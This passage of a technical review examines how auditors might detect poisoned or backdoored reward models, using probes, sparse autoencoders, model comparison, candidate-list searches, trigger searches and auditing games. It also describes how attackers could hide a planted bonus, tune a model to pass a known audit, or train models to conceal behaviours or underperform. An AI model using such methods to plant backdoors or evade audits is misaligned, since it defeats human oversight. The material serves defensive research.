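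The auditor also has to notice the change. Baumgärtner and colleagues knew which names to count, and Lamparth and colleagues knew to measure confidence. The latter describe a clean result as evidence only about the features the auditor measured. Comparing word counts between the two policies extends the search to any brand or phrase, but it would not detect a policy that had started giving subtly worse advice about one medicine in ordinary words.

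Optimization also cannot reveal a trigger that is missing from the prompts. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, policies trained against poisoned reward models remained as harmless as before on prompts without the trigger. Even when the training prompts included the trigger, the smallest amounts of poisoned data that corrupted the reward model did not reliably corrupt the policy. A badly poisoned reward model can therefore produce a policy that passes every test, until someone trains against that reward model for longer or with different prompts.

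### What the audit costs

Best-of-32 on 1,000 prompts requires generating and scoring 32,000 responses. If each response is 200 tokens and the policy and reward model have 8 billion parameters each, this takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A data-centre GPU running at 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about half an hour, but generating text is usually less efficient than that, so a few hours is a safer estimate. A clean reference model can score the same responses, which adds 32,000 scores but no new responses.

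Full training takes far more compute than the audit. Baumgärtner and colleagues had 39,000 training prompts in SHP. At 32 samples each, a round takes about 1.2 million responses and three rounds take 3.7 million, so the audit needs less than 1% as many. A GRPO run takes about three times as much compute per response as best-of-N, because GRPO also has to update the policy and compare it with the original. Even so, Lamparth and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single rented GPU, and each 300-step run by Lyu and colleagues took 76,800 responses.

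Reading the responses may take longer than the computation. A person would need around ten hours to read a thousand winning responses of about 150 words each, and the auditor should read the reference model's choices as well. A language model can do the first pass, but it may not flag a friendly sentence about Larkfield eggs unless it also sees how rarely the reference model chose one.

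## Inspecting a reward model's internal features

The checks described so far use only the reward model's scores. An auditor who has the weights can also examine the numbers the model computes before it outputs a score. If a poisoned model gives a bonus to a brand, some of those numbers must represent the brand, and some later step must use them to raise the score.

### From activations to a score

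A reward model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation. In the smaller of the two models that Shi and colleagues trained for *SAFER*, each list has 2,048 numbers. The last step, the reward head, takes the final activation h of the last token and computes

$$r = w\cdot h + b,$$

where w is a fixed list of weights, b is a constant and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results.

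Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern of numbers v that the model adds to its activations in proportion to how strongly the concept is present. If h contains five units of the direction for "praise of Larkfield eggs" and w·v is 0.3, the praise adds 1.5 points to the score.

That simple multiplication works only at the last step, because earlier activations still pass through further layers. To measure the effect of a direction there, researchers change it and run the rest of the model again. They can set its strength to zero (ablation) or multiply it (steering), then record how the score moves. Doing this for tens of thousands of directions is slow, so they often start with attribution patching, which estimates every effect from the gradient of the score:

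$$r(z_j\to 0)-r\;\approx\;-z_j\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_j},$$

where z_j is the strength of direction j. The estimate is good only if the score changes in roughly a straight line as z_j falls to zero, so researchers check the largest effects by real ablation. They should also check how the margin between two responses moves.

### Probes for a bias with a name

A linear probe is a single direction that measures how strongly a chosen concept is present. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built probes for five reward models by subtracting averages. To find the direction for uncertainty, they paired answers that open with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with the same answers stated flatly. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average final activations of the two groups, the probe p and the corrected activation are

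$$p=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert},\qquad h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

With α = 1, the second formula removes the component of h along the probe. The reward head then scores the remainder without retraining.

This correction worked for several simple biases. Wording the correct answer with uncertainty had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and the correction reduced that drop in all five models. A length probe built only from school mathematics problems also worked on RewardBench 2. In DeBERTa, an older model that scores long answers higher, it cut the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

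The corrections barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was 70.1% before and between 69.3% and 70.1% after, although the formal test ruled out only a loss of five points or more. The right strength varied by model. When Fein and colleagues also removed directions for stated confidence at strength α = 1, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

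On questions the reward models could answer correctly by themselves, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. Fein and colleagues concluded that this direction also encodes information the model needs.

For an auditor who suspects Larkfield, a probe at the final layer adds less than one might expect. Because the reward head is linear,

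$$w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)=\text{mean score with praise}-\text{mean score without it},$$

which is the mean margin from the counterfactual pairs described earlier. The probe therefore gives the same evidence of a bonus as the scores do. It also gives the auditor a way to remove the bonus, but that repair needs testing on new responses, since with α = 1 it brings the average margin on the original pairs to exactly zero by construction. If the probe comes from praise against no praise, it may also capture enthusiasm in general, which the earlier control with a rival brand would help to remove.

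Suppose a trigger in the prompt shifts the final activations of safer responses by a_s on average, and those of more harmful responses by a_h. The average margin changes by w·(a_s − a_h), but a probe built from all triggered and untriggered text together measures the average of the two shifts. If the shifts are opposite, they cancel and the probe misses the reversal. The auditor would need the trigger to measure the two shifts separately.

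### SAFER's search for safety features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns thousands of directions at once from unlabelled activations. It rewrites an activation x as a long list z that is mostly zeros, then tries to rebuild x from that list. In the version that Shi and colleagues used,

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}},$$

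and training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂. TopK keeps the 64 largest of 16,384 entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry is called a feature, and its column in W_dec is the direction it adds to the activation. Because so few features can be active at once, many of them end up responding to one recognizable thing, such as insults or talk of personal data.

Shi and colleagues took activations from three quarters of the way through a reward model trained on safety preferences. They trained the SAE first on 100 million tokens of general text, then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data. To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over all chosen responses, h⁺, and over all rejected ones, h⁻, and computed

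$$s=\frac{h^+-h^-}{h^++h^-+C},$$

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4 if C is 100. One with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 0.02, so C stops rarely active features from reaching the top by luck.

GPT-4o then read examples of text that activated the top-ranked features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features that received a 5. To check GPT-4o's ratings, they had people rate 500 randomly chosen features. The human ratings matched GPT-4o's for more than 80% of these features and never differed by more than two points.

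The labels do not always show how a feature affects the ranking. GPT-4o described feature 11702 as emphasizing the avoidance of harmful content, but the paper lists it among those associated with unsafe behaviour. In one of its example pairs, the rejected response refuses to explain a move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature may therefore respond partly to needless refusals, which annotators had good reason to reject.

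A difference in a feature's activation between chosen and rejected responses also doesn't prove that the reward model uses the feature. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) examined features in 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning, and the high-reward ones were longer. A feature that separates such groups may track length or whether the solution is finished, rather than reasoning quality.

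Shi and colleagues directly tested feature 3389, which responds to refusals and warnings against violence, by multiplying its activity by five. This raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 ordinary chat pairs. The result is good evidence that the feature affects safety scores, but they call the test preliminary and report it for only one of the 32 features. Their poisoning experiment, described earlier, adds indirect support, since reversing labels chosen with these features damaged safety accuracy far more than reversing randomly chosen labels.

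The same procedure may not find a brand, because it starts from a broad topic that appears in most of the preference pairs, and its formula gives rare features low scores. With 64 of 16,384 features active at a time, the average feature is active on about 0.4% of sentences. Suppose one response in 1,000 praises Larkfield, in one of its ten sentences, and a feature responds to that praise with average strength. Even if every such response was the chosen one in its pair, the feature would score only about 0.025, while the top feature in *SAFER* scored 0.59. Reducing C to a tenth of its value would raise the brand feature's score to about 0.2, but it would also raise the scores of rare features that differ between chosen and rejected responses by chance.

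The SAE's training data matters too. When Shi and colleagues skipped the second stage and trained the SAE only on general text, reversing the 0.5% of labels selected using its features lowered safety accuracy by 1.2 points instead of 9.2. An SAE trained on little text about a target may represent it poorly.

### Ranking features by their effect on the score

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) looked for features that affect a reward model's score. The model was based on GPT-J, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained on HH-RLHF. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 32,000 features on each of six layers, and selected the 2,000 response pairs whose scores differed most. They then used attribution patching to find the 300 features with the largest estimated effects and ablated them one at a time.

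Riggs and Brinkmann inspected a reward model's internal features without first naming a concept to look for, and found some odd preferences. One feature responded to "I don't know". Removing that feature raised the score of one chosen response from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged. Other features lowered the score for repeated text and for parts of web addresses. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did conceding that the user was right. Riggs and Brinkmann confirmed these effects by writing new responses and by removing the features.

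The features never explained the whole effect. Ablating three features for conceding an error lowered the inflated scores, but not to the level of the plain answer. SAEs on later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the activations less accurately. Riggs and Brinkmann also found features that responded to famous people and films, but could not use them to change scores in the expected way, which is the most discouraging result for someone looking for a brand name. They suspected that these features responded to items in a list.

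Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that the features were very superficial, since a blanket penalty for web addresses is a poor account of what people want. Riggs and Brinkmann replied that the reward model was weak and its data inconsistent. Another reader's count supports part of that answer. In the HH-RLHF training data, "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. The penalty had come from the data, as a poisoned preference would. The second objection was that a person could read high-scoring responses, guess what they had in common and test the guess by editing, without any SAE. Riggs and Brinkmann thought features could better isolate the cause of a particular difference, but they had not compared the two approaches and doubted that their current version would find unknown flaws across a large dataset.

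A later attempt on a stronger model somewhat supports that doubt. Wang and colleagues, who measured the Skywork model's preference for lists on how-to prompts, first looked for undesirable SAE features that raised the reward. They write that these experiments "were not as fruitful" as the method they eventually published, which uses only inputs and scores. They still consider the SAE approach viable but give no details of what went wrong.

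### Comparing with the starting model

Most features inside a reward model come from the language model it was built on, so an auditor could look only at what reward-model training changed. The starting model is often easy to get, unlike a version of the reward model trained without poisoned data. For instance, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which anyone can download.

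Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed a simple form of this comparison for language models. They run the original and the retrained model on the same ordinary web text. At each position, every token v in the vocabulary has a logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability that v comes next. For each context x, they calculate

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{retrained}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

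and keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases. After 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, they list the 100 tokens that made the cut most often. A model retrained on documents about baking may give "cake" a small boost even in text about something else. The boost can be far too small to change what the model writes and still show up in this count.

Their most relevant test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models like, and then to conceal them (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The ranked list of tokens included some related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, and one belief was about code in that language. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and another belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.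 Generic tokens such as "math" could match one of 52 beliefs by chance, but "Kotlin" and "chocolate" are less likely to be chance matches. The results also depended on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

Kocher and colleagues examined an ordinary language model, although the beliefs were about reward models. A reward model has a reward head in place of the starting model's logit layer, so the two produce different kinds of output. An auditor could attach the starting model's output layer to the reward model's activations and compare the resulting logits, but nothing in reward training keeps those activations compatible with that layer.

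Alternatively, the auditor could compare two reward models, using each possible one-token response v in place of the next token:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\tilde r_{\text{suspect}}(x,v)-\tilde r_{\text{reference}}(x,v).$$

The tilde marks scores that the auditor has centred and rescaled within each prompt. Scoring the entire vocabulary is practical, and the code released with *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* includes such a search. But the method would now need a clean reference model instead of the starting model. It could also miss a bonus for praise, because "Larkfield" alone is not praise and may span several tokens.

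Dilution is another obstacle. Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data to make the target harder to find, and their method still outperformed an earlier one based on activations. But even their most diluted mixture had one document on the target for every two ordinary ones. A poisoner who alters 1% of the preference pairs leaves a much fainter trace, mixed in with all the changes from legitimate reward training.

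### Whether anyone has found a planted target this way

Nobody appears to have found an unknown target in a poisoned reward model by inspecting its internals. Shi and colleagues had poisoned models but did not report searching inside them. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes training a sparse autoencoder on each layer of a reward model and correcting for a "backdoor", but it uses the word as a term from causal statistics, unrelated to poisoning.

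The closest result is in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, the study of Rando and Tramèr's poisoned model. The researchers added the trigger to prompts and kept the comparisons whose ranking changed from right to wrong. For each pair, they averaged the SAE features over each response's tokens and took the absolute difference between the two averages. They trained a small classifier on these differences to tell triggered pairs from clean ones. On HH-RLHF it was 92.7% accurate, compared with 54.3% for a classifier trained on raw activations.

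The researchers also ranked features by how much the trigger increased their activity, then suppressed the highest-ranked ones. This restored the correct ranking of responses in 95.1% of the triggered comparisons and preserved it in 95.6% of the clean ones. The same procedure on raw activations restored it in only 0.8% of the triggered comparisons. When the researchers traced the suspicious features back to individual tokens, the trigger was among the three most influential.

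These results depended on knowing the trigger, because the researchers used it to make the examples that trained the classifier and selected the features. The experiment shows that the attack leaves a recognizable mark inside the model, and that someone with triggered examples can find and largely erase it. The classifier would be a weak alarm for unknown prompts. If it had the same 7.3% error rate on pairs with and without the trigger, and one comparison in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about one alarm in 80 would be correct.

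Each method requires the auditor to start with something:

| Method | Named target | Second model | Access to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (Fein and colleagues) | yes, with paired examples | no | final activations and reward head |
| Chosen-versus-rejected ranking (Shi and colleagues) | a broad topic, and pairs that show it | no | weights |
| Ranking by effect on the score (Riggs and Brinkmann) | no, but the text must contain it | no | weights |
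| Classifier for triggered pairs (*Preference Instability in Reward Models*) | yes, the trigger | no | weights |
| Logit comparison (Kocher and colleagues) | no | the starting model | logits, which a reward model lacks |

Ranking features by their effect on the score comes closest to what an auditor needs when they don't already suspect a particular bias. It might find a bonus for a brand if the brand appeared often enough in the text, but the trouble Riggs and Brinkmann had with famous names is a reason for caution.

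Work on poisoned language models is moving towards searching for backdoors without a known trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares SAE designs, names this as a goal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) cautions that a feature that responds to a trigger may only detect it, while a different feature causes the change in behaviour. This applies equally to reward models. A feature that only detects the trigger is enough to alert an auditor, but suppressing it could leave the attack working.

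## Searching for a target nobody has named

An auditor who suspects no particular target can write a list of candidates and test every one. The chance of success is then

$$P(\text{target found})=P(\text{target on the list})\times P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{target on the list}).$$

Better tests raise only the second factor. If the list omits the target, the search fails however many pairs the auditor scores.

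### Testing 10,000 names

An auditor could start with a list of 10,000 companies, products, people and causes, make 20 counterfactual pairs for each name, and count how often the reward model prefers the response that praises the name. If the rates match those in the HH-RLHF experiments of Baumgärtner and colleagues, a clean model prefers the praise in 22% of pairs, and a poisoned model does so in 88% of pairs about its target.

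Testing 10,000 names with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would produce about 100 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole search below 5%, each test can have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05/10,000, or five in a million. A clean name wins 14 or more of its 20 pairs 6.1 times in a million, which is slightly too often. It wins 15 or more only 0.7 times in a million, so the cutoff is 15. In the poisoned model, the target name reaches this cutoff 97% of the time.

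| Names tested | False-alarm rate allowed per name | Wins needed out of 20 | Chance of catching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 12 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 15 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 17 | 79% |

Using 25 pairs per name instead of 20 raises the chance of catching the target on the longest list to about 98%. A list 100 times as long therefore needs only a quarter more pairs per name.

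Searching 10,000 names requires 400,000 scores. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 200-token responses, this takes about four hours on the GPU assumed earlier for best-of-N. The 200,000 pairs would cost about $480 at the price Reber and colleagues paid for double rewriting.

### Names that differ without any poisoning

The calculation assumes that a clean model has the same win rate for every name. But among the six names that Baumgärtner and colleagues used, the clean models' win rates had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If the rates for 10,000 names followed a beta distribution with that spread and a mean of 22%, the auditor should expect about two false alarms instead of 0.007. Two names are easy to examine by hand, though this estimate relies on data for only six names.

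The same test fails on the Reddit data. Clean models preferred the target response in 65% of pairs, and a name with that rate would win all 20 pairs about once in 5,500 tries, so even a perfect score would not be significant after the correction. Distinguishing 65% from the poisoned models' 90% would take more than 100 pairs per name.

The Bonferroni correction protects only against false positives that arise by chance. If a clean reward model prefers praise for a famous charity, testing more pairs will make that preference more statistically significant. Ranking names by how much the suspect model's preference differs from a clean reference model's would remove much of this effect.

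### Letting a language model propose the candidates

A list of names omits targets that are not names, such as a habit of recommending surgery over medication. Wang and colleagues, who measured the Skywork model's formatting preferences, built a six-step search that generates its own list. They ran it separately on 20 topics, such as conspiracy theories and Python debugging, using prompts that language models had written for each topic.

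1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model sees several answers to one prompt with their scores and suggests features that might explain the ranking. The researchers reverse the scores first, to steer it towards features that people would dislike. They also don't tell it that it is looking for reward-model biases, because it might then repeat the well-known ones. After merging similar suggestions, they keep 64.
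2. A language model adds each feature to existing answers while changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions. The average change is R(A), where A is the feature.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, compares the same versions. J(A) is the share of comparisons in which it prefers the version with the feature. A feature counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.
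5. The search keeps the 16 features that best combine a high R(A) with a low J(A), and a language model writes four variations of each. Five rounds test 320 features per topic.
6. The researchers test the last 10 features on new prompts with rewriters from three companies, apply a Bonferroni correction and discard any feature that people would not mind.

Seventeen features from seven of the 20 topics survived. Ten of these features were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen prompts. For example, the reward model favoured answers that quoted a named official without a citation, and answers that claimed the assistant learns continuously from its conversations.

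The strangest finding was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. Its ancestors in the search were:

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra space between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

None of the original answers had triple spacing. One of them contained a typing error, which prompted the first suggested feature, and successive mutations of that feature led to triple spacing. The first two features in this line lowered the reward, so a search that kept only features with a positive effect would have dropped the line before finding the bias.

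The search can also find a special case of a broader feature. After seeing the result about unsourced quotations, Wang and colleagues tested the more general feature of invented details about an event that never happened. These details raised the score by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time.

The method usually compares a rewritten answer with the untouched original, so a rewriter's tidying can look like an effect of the feature, as the double-rewriting experiments showed. Using three rewriters helps, unless all three tidy in the same way. Five rounds of mutation did better than a single large batch of suggestions, but the researchers ran each version only once.

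Wang and colleagues note that the method works for any two models, so a poisoning audit could replace the judge with a clean reference model. The method would then search for features that the suspect model rewards and the reference model does not.

### What the automated search would miss

Wang and colleagues injected known biases to see which ones the first step can suggest. They added a bonus to an ordinary reward model's score whenever a response opened with a word like "Sure", used section headers or contained a list. They subtracted the same amount from the comparison model's score and added random noise to both scores.

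The language model often suggested the affirmative opening even when noise nearly hid the bonus, which suggests that it was partly listing features it found in the answers, whether or not they affected the score. Success depended heavily on how common the feature already was. It was highest when many answers had the feature and many did not, and it fell when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each point rests on only 10 trials, so even a perfect result is compatible with a true success rate of 72%. The test also covered only the first step, not the later mutations.

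A brand bonus is hard to find with this method. If 0.1% of answers mention the brand, a sample of 1,000 will contain no mentions 37% of the time and exactly one mention another 37%. Mutation is unlikely to make up for this. Extra spacing already raised the score before the search reached triple spacing, but a bonus for Larkfield doesn't raise the score for other egg brands. The search might test "recommends a specific product" and drop it because it lowers the score.

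*RewardExplainer*, by He and colleagues, uses the add-and-remove test described earlier to sort proposed explanations into passes and failures, then trains small language models on the results to propose more that would pass. The share of proposals that passed both parts of the test rose to between 38% and 48%, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

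They then used 50 pairs of responses to identify six general biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including biases toward padding, repeating the user's details back and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. Retraining the model on examples that penalized these biases raised its score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining it on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2. Much of the gain therefore came from extra training rather than from finding the biases.

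He and colleagues did not test a planted target. Fifty pairs contain 100 responses, and a brand mentioned in 0.1% of responses would appear in a sample that size only about one time in ten. Grouping explanations into general patterns would also tend to discard one that applied to a single pair. An auditor could improve the odds by giving the explainer only pairs that the suspect model and a clean reference model rank differently, where a planted preference should be more common.

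### Searching for a trigger

Most searches for planted behaviour have been for backdoors in language models, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 models with backdoors. They assumed that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model.

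Their most successful method inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. They also added the real trigger to these tokens, and it stood out wherever the backdoor worked. Three methods that used the model's gradients to build a trigger from scratch never found the real one and instead produced strings that bypassed the model's safety training as ordinary jailbreaks do.

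An auditor should be able to run the same search on a reward model by measuring the margin between a safe and a harmful response instead of checking generated text. The result shows that testing works when the list contains the target, but Hughes and colleagues guaranteed that it did. An auditor could try every token as a trigger, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion two-token triggers. Some of the backdoors in Hughes and colleagues' work had no fixed string. One responded to prompts written in the style of Generation Z, and another gave negative answers whenever a certain person came up.

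*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition to find triggers without such a list. The organizers had poisoned five chat models by the method of Rando and Tramèr, each with a different trigger. For each model, entrants looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. Twelve teams submitted valid entries. One found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed another by an exclamation mark. Five of the 12 teams submitted strings whose combined effect was less than a quarter of the real triggers'.

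The two best teams compared the five models. All five came from the same base model, so the embeddings of the tokens in a model's trigger tended to have changed more in that model than in the others. For four of the models, this reduced one team's list of candidate tokens from 32,000 to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have a set of models like this to compare.

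Entrants had other advantages. They knew that every model had a trigger, and the organizers told them that no trigger contained spaces and that some were readable English. The organizers had poisoned 25% of the data, 50 times the smallest share that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models. Entrants also had a clean reward model to score each attempt, which an auditor may lack. For safety targets, an auditor can partly make up for this by taking pairs whose safer response is obvious and looking for strings that reverse the ranking.

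A team could score highly without finding the trigger. For one model, the winning string produced more harmful answers than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. A search of a reward model would also find accidental weaknesses, which the auditor would struggle to tell from planted ones.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known auditing game in 2025, which is the source of the 52 false beliefs about reward models described earlier. Kocher and colleagues recount that some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. They also describe a game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

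Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such games repeatable with *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent investigate them. The agent could make ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's activations helped less, and a tool that steered the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

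These tools work mainly because the text a language model generates can reveal things, and a reward model cannot generate such text. The useful finding for auditing a reward model is that varied inputs mattered more than clever questions.

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as which tool they used to look for it. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but gave much smaller gains on models trained on examples of it. Those gains mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the models harder not to confess. Preference poisoning also trains a model on examples, so the lower rates are probably a better guide to how well these tools would find a poisoned target.

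*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines this problem using model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault so that they can study it. The paper reports audits of 163 models, each with one of three biases in medical reasoning that it had learned adequately. The auditor identified racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. When the auditor had no access to a model's internals, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A single-score reward model writes no reasoning, so an auditor has no such mentions to look for.

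Wang, Bau and Wallace also found that models that had kept more of their general ability revealed more about some biases and less about others. These are correlations, but they are a reason not to assume that a detection rate measured on one set of planted faults holds for another. A fair test of reward-model audits would need several kinds of target, planted in several ways, in models that otherwise score normally.

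### What theory rules out

Theoretical results limit what any search can achieve, depending on what the attacker controls. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who carries out the whole training. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can easily check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves normally unless an input carries a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered and original models differ, and seeing some signed inputs doesn't help them create new ones.

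This guarantee covers auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. In a second construction, the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that only for two simple kinds of network built on random features.

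An attacker who can only poison data cannot plant a trigger rule with this kind of protection, as Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on labelled examples makes a model follow the rule, an auditor with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. A rule too hard to learn from examples therefore can't be planted with them. The argument extends to poisoned preference pairs such as Rando and Tramèr's, provided the rule enters training only through labels or data computed from them.

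Kaneko tested this on language models with rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the auditor's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models scored about 50%, which is chance.

The theorem assumes that the auditor already has examples that activate the backdoor, so it doesn't solve the problem of the list. It also doesn't protect someone who downloads a reward model, because whoever published the weights could have edited them directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights.

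However, a perfectly hidden backdoor would have limited use in a reward model. A policy would almost never produce a valid signature by accident, so it could not learn to exploit the backdoor in ordinary training. The attacker would have to get signed text into the training prompts or the policy's responses. For a policy to learn to exploit a bonus without the attacker's further help, the bonus must reward something the policy already produces, which an auditor can also sample.

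An attack can also target a natural group of inputs without using a trigger. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that reduce a classifier's accuracy on one such group. They assumed that the data divides into k separate groups and that the learner decides each group's labels using only that group's data. The smallest of k groups in a dataset of n examples has at most n/k members. Roughly that many false examples can outnumber the true ones, and the learner cannot tell which set is false. With 100,000 examples and 1,000 groups, about 100 false examples would be enough to corrupt the smallest group.

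Real networks only partly fit these assumptions. In one experiment on photographs of faces, adding about 29 mislabelled examples raised the error on one group by 50 percentage points, but no group in any experiment fell to zero accuracy. The theorem also excludes human help. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a carefully labelled validation set could expose an attack, but note that whoever builds it must know which groups an attacker might choose.

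### Shortening the list

An auditor can start by asking who would benefit from poisoning the model and listing the targets they would choose. Companies gain from praise of their products and criticism of their rivals', and political groups from favourable treatment of their causes. The list would include safety judgments and all six names that Baumgärtner and colleagues chose. But outsiders can't guess every motive. The list would miss a local firm, a private grudge or an experiment by a bored annotator, so it is better for deciding what to test first than what to leave out.

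Some targets are also easier to poison than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in a standard dataset varied widely in vulnerability, even under the strongest attacks. Baumgärtner and colleagues found praise easier to implant than criticism. Testers can also use these differences to decide what to test first, though a determined attacker may accept a difficult target.

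The auditor can build a less speculative list by sampling 100,000 of the policy's own responses to the prompts planned for training and extracting every name. The auditor can then use the formula for the optimal policy to estimate how much harm a missed name could do.

| Share of responses with the name | Chance that the sample misses it | Share at the optimum, bonus of 5β | Share at the optimum, bonus of 10β |
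|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | almost none | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.5% | 68.8% |
| 0.001% | 37% | 0.15% | 18% |
| 0.0001% | 90% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

Names that the sample is likely to miss remain rare after training unless the bonus is large relative to β. This protection is incomplete, because with β at 0.05, even a bonus of 10β is only half a point. But a run of 100,000 responses would produce a name with a 0.001% share only about once, so training would have little chance to reward it. The auditor should repeat the sampling if the policy or the prompts change, because a name absent from one policy's answers may be common in another's.

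### An attacker who knows the list

If auditors publish a list, an attacker can choose a target that isn't on it, or keep a listed target and weaken the effect. If the poisoned model preferred praise in only 50% of pairs instead of 88%, the 20-pair test would catch it about 2% of the time. Raising that chance back to 80% would take about 80 pairs per name. However, weakening the effect also shrinks the bonus, which reduces the attacker's influence on the policy.

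Restricting the bonus to certain prompts is an easier way to hide it. Suppose the reward model favours Larkfield only in answers about children's meals, and one in 20 of the auditor's prompts is about that. The poisoned model would then win an average of about 5.1 of the 20 pairs, against 4.4 for a clean model. To find the bonus, the auditor has to test combinations of names and topics. With 10,000 names and 50 topics, there are 500,000 combinations, and the cutoff rises to 16 wins. The test still detects an 88% preference 92% of the time, but it needs 10 million pairs, or about a week of scoring on the same GPU. A third condition would multiply the work again, but would also reduce the number of responses that could receive the bonus.

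An attacker who publishes the model can run a known audit before release and adjust the model until it passes. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the same problem with a defence that adds random noise to inputs to disrupt a backdoor. An attacker who knows what kind of noise to expect can build a backdoor that survives it.

Auditors can respond by choosing the names, topics and wording at random after the model's release. If each auditor can test only a tenth of the 500,000 combinations, a single audit has about a 9% chance of catching the Larkfield bonus. Ten auditors who choose independently and share their results have about a 62% chance.
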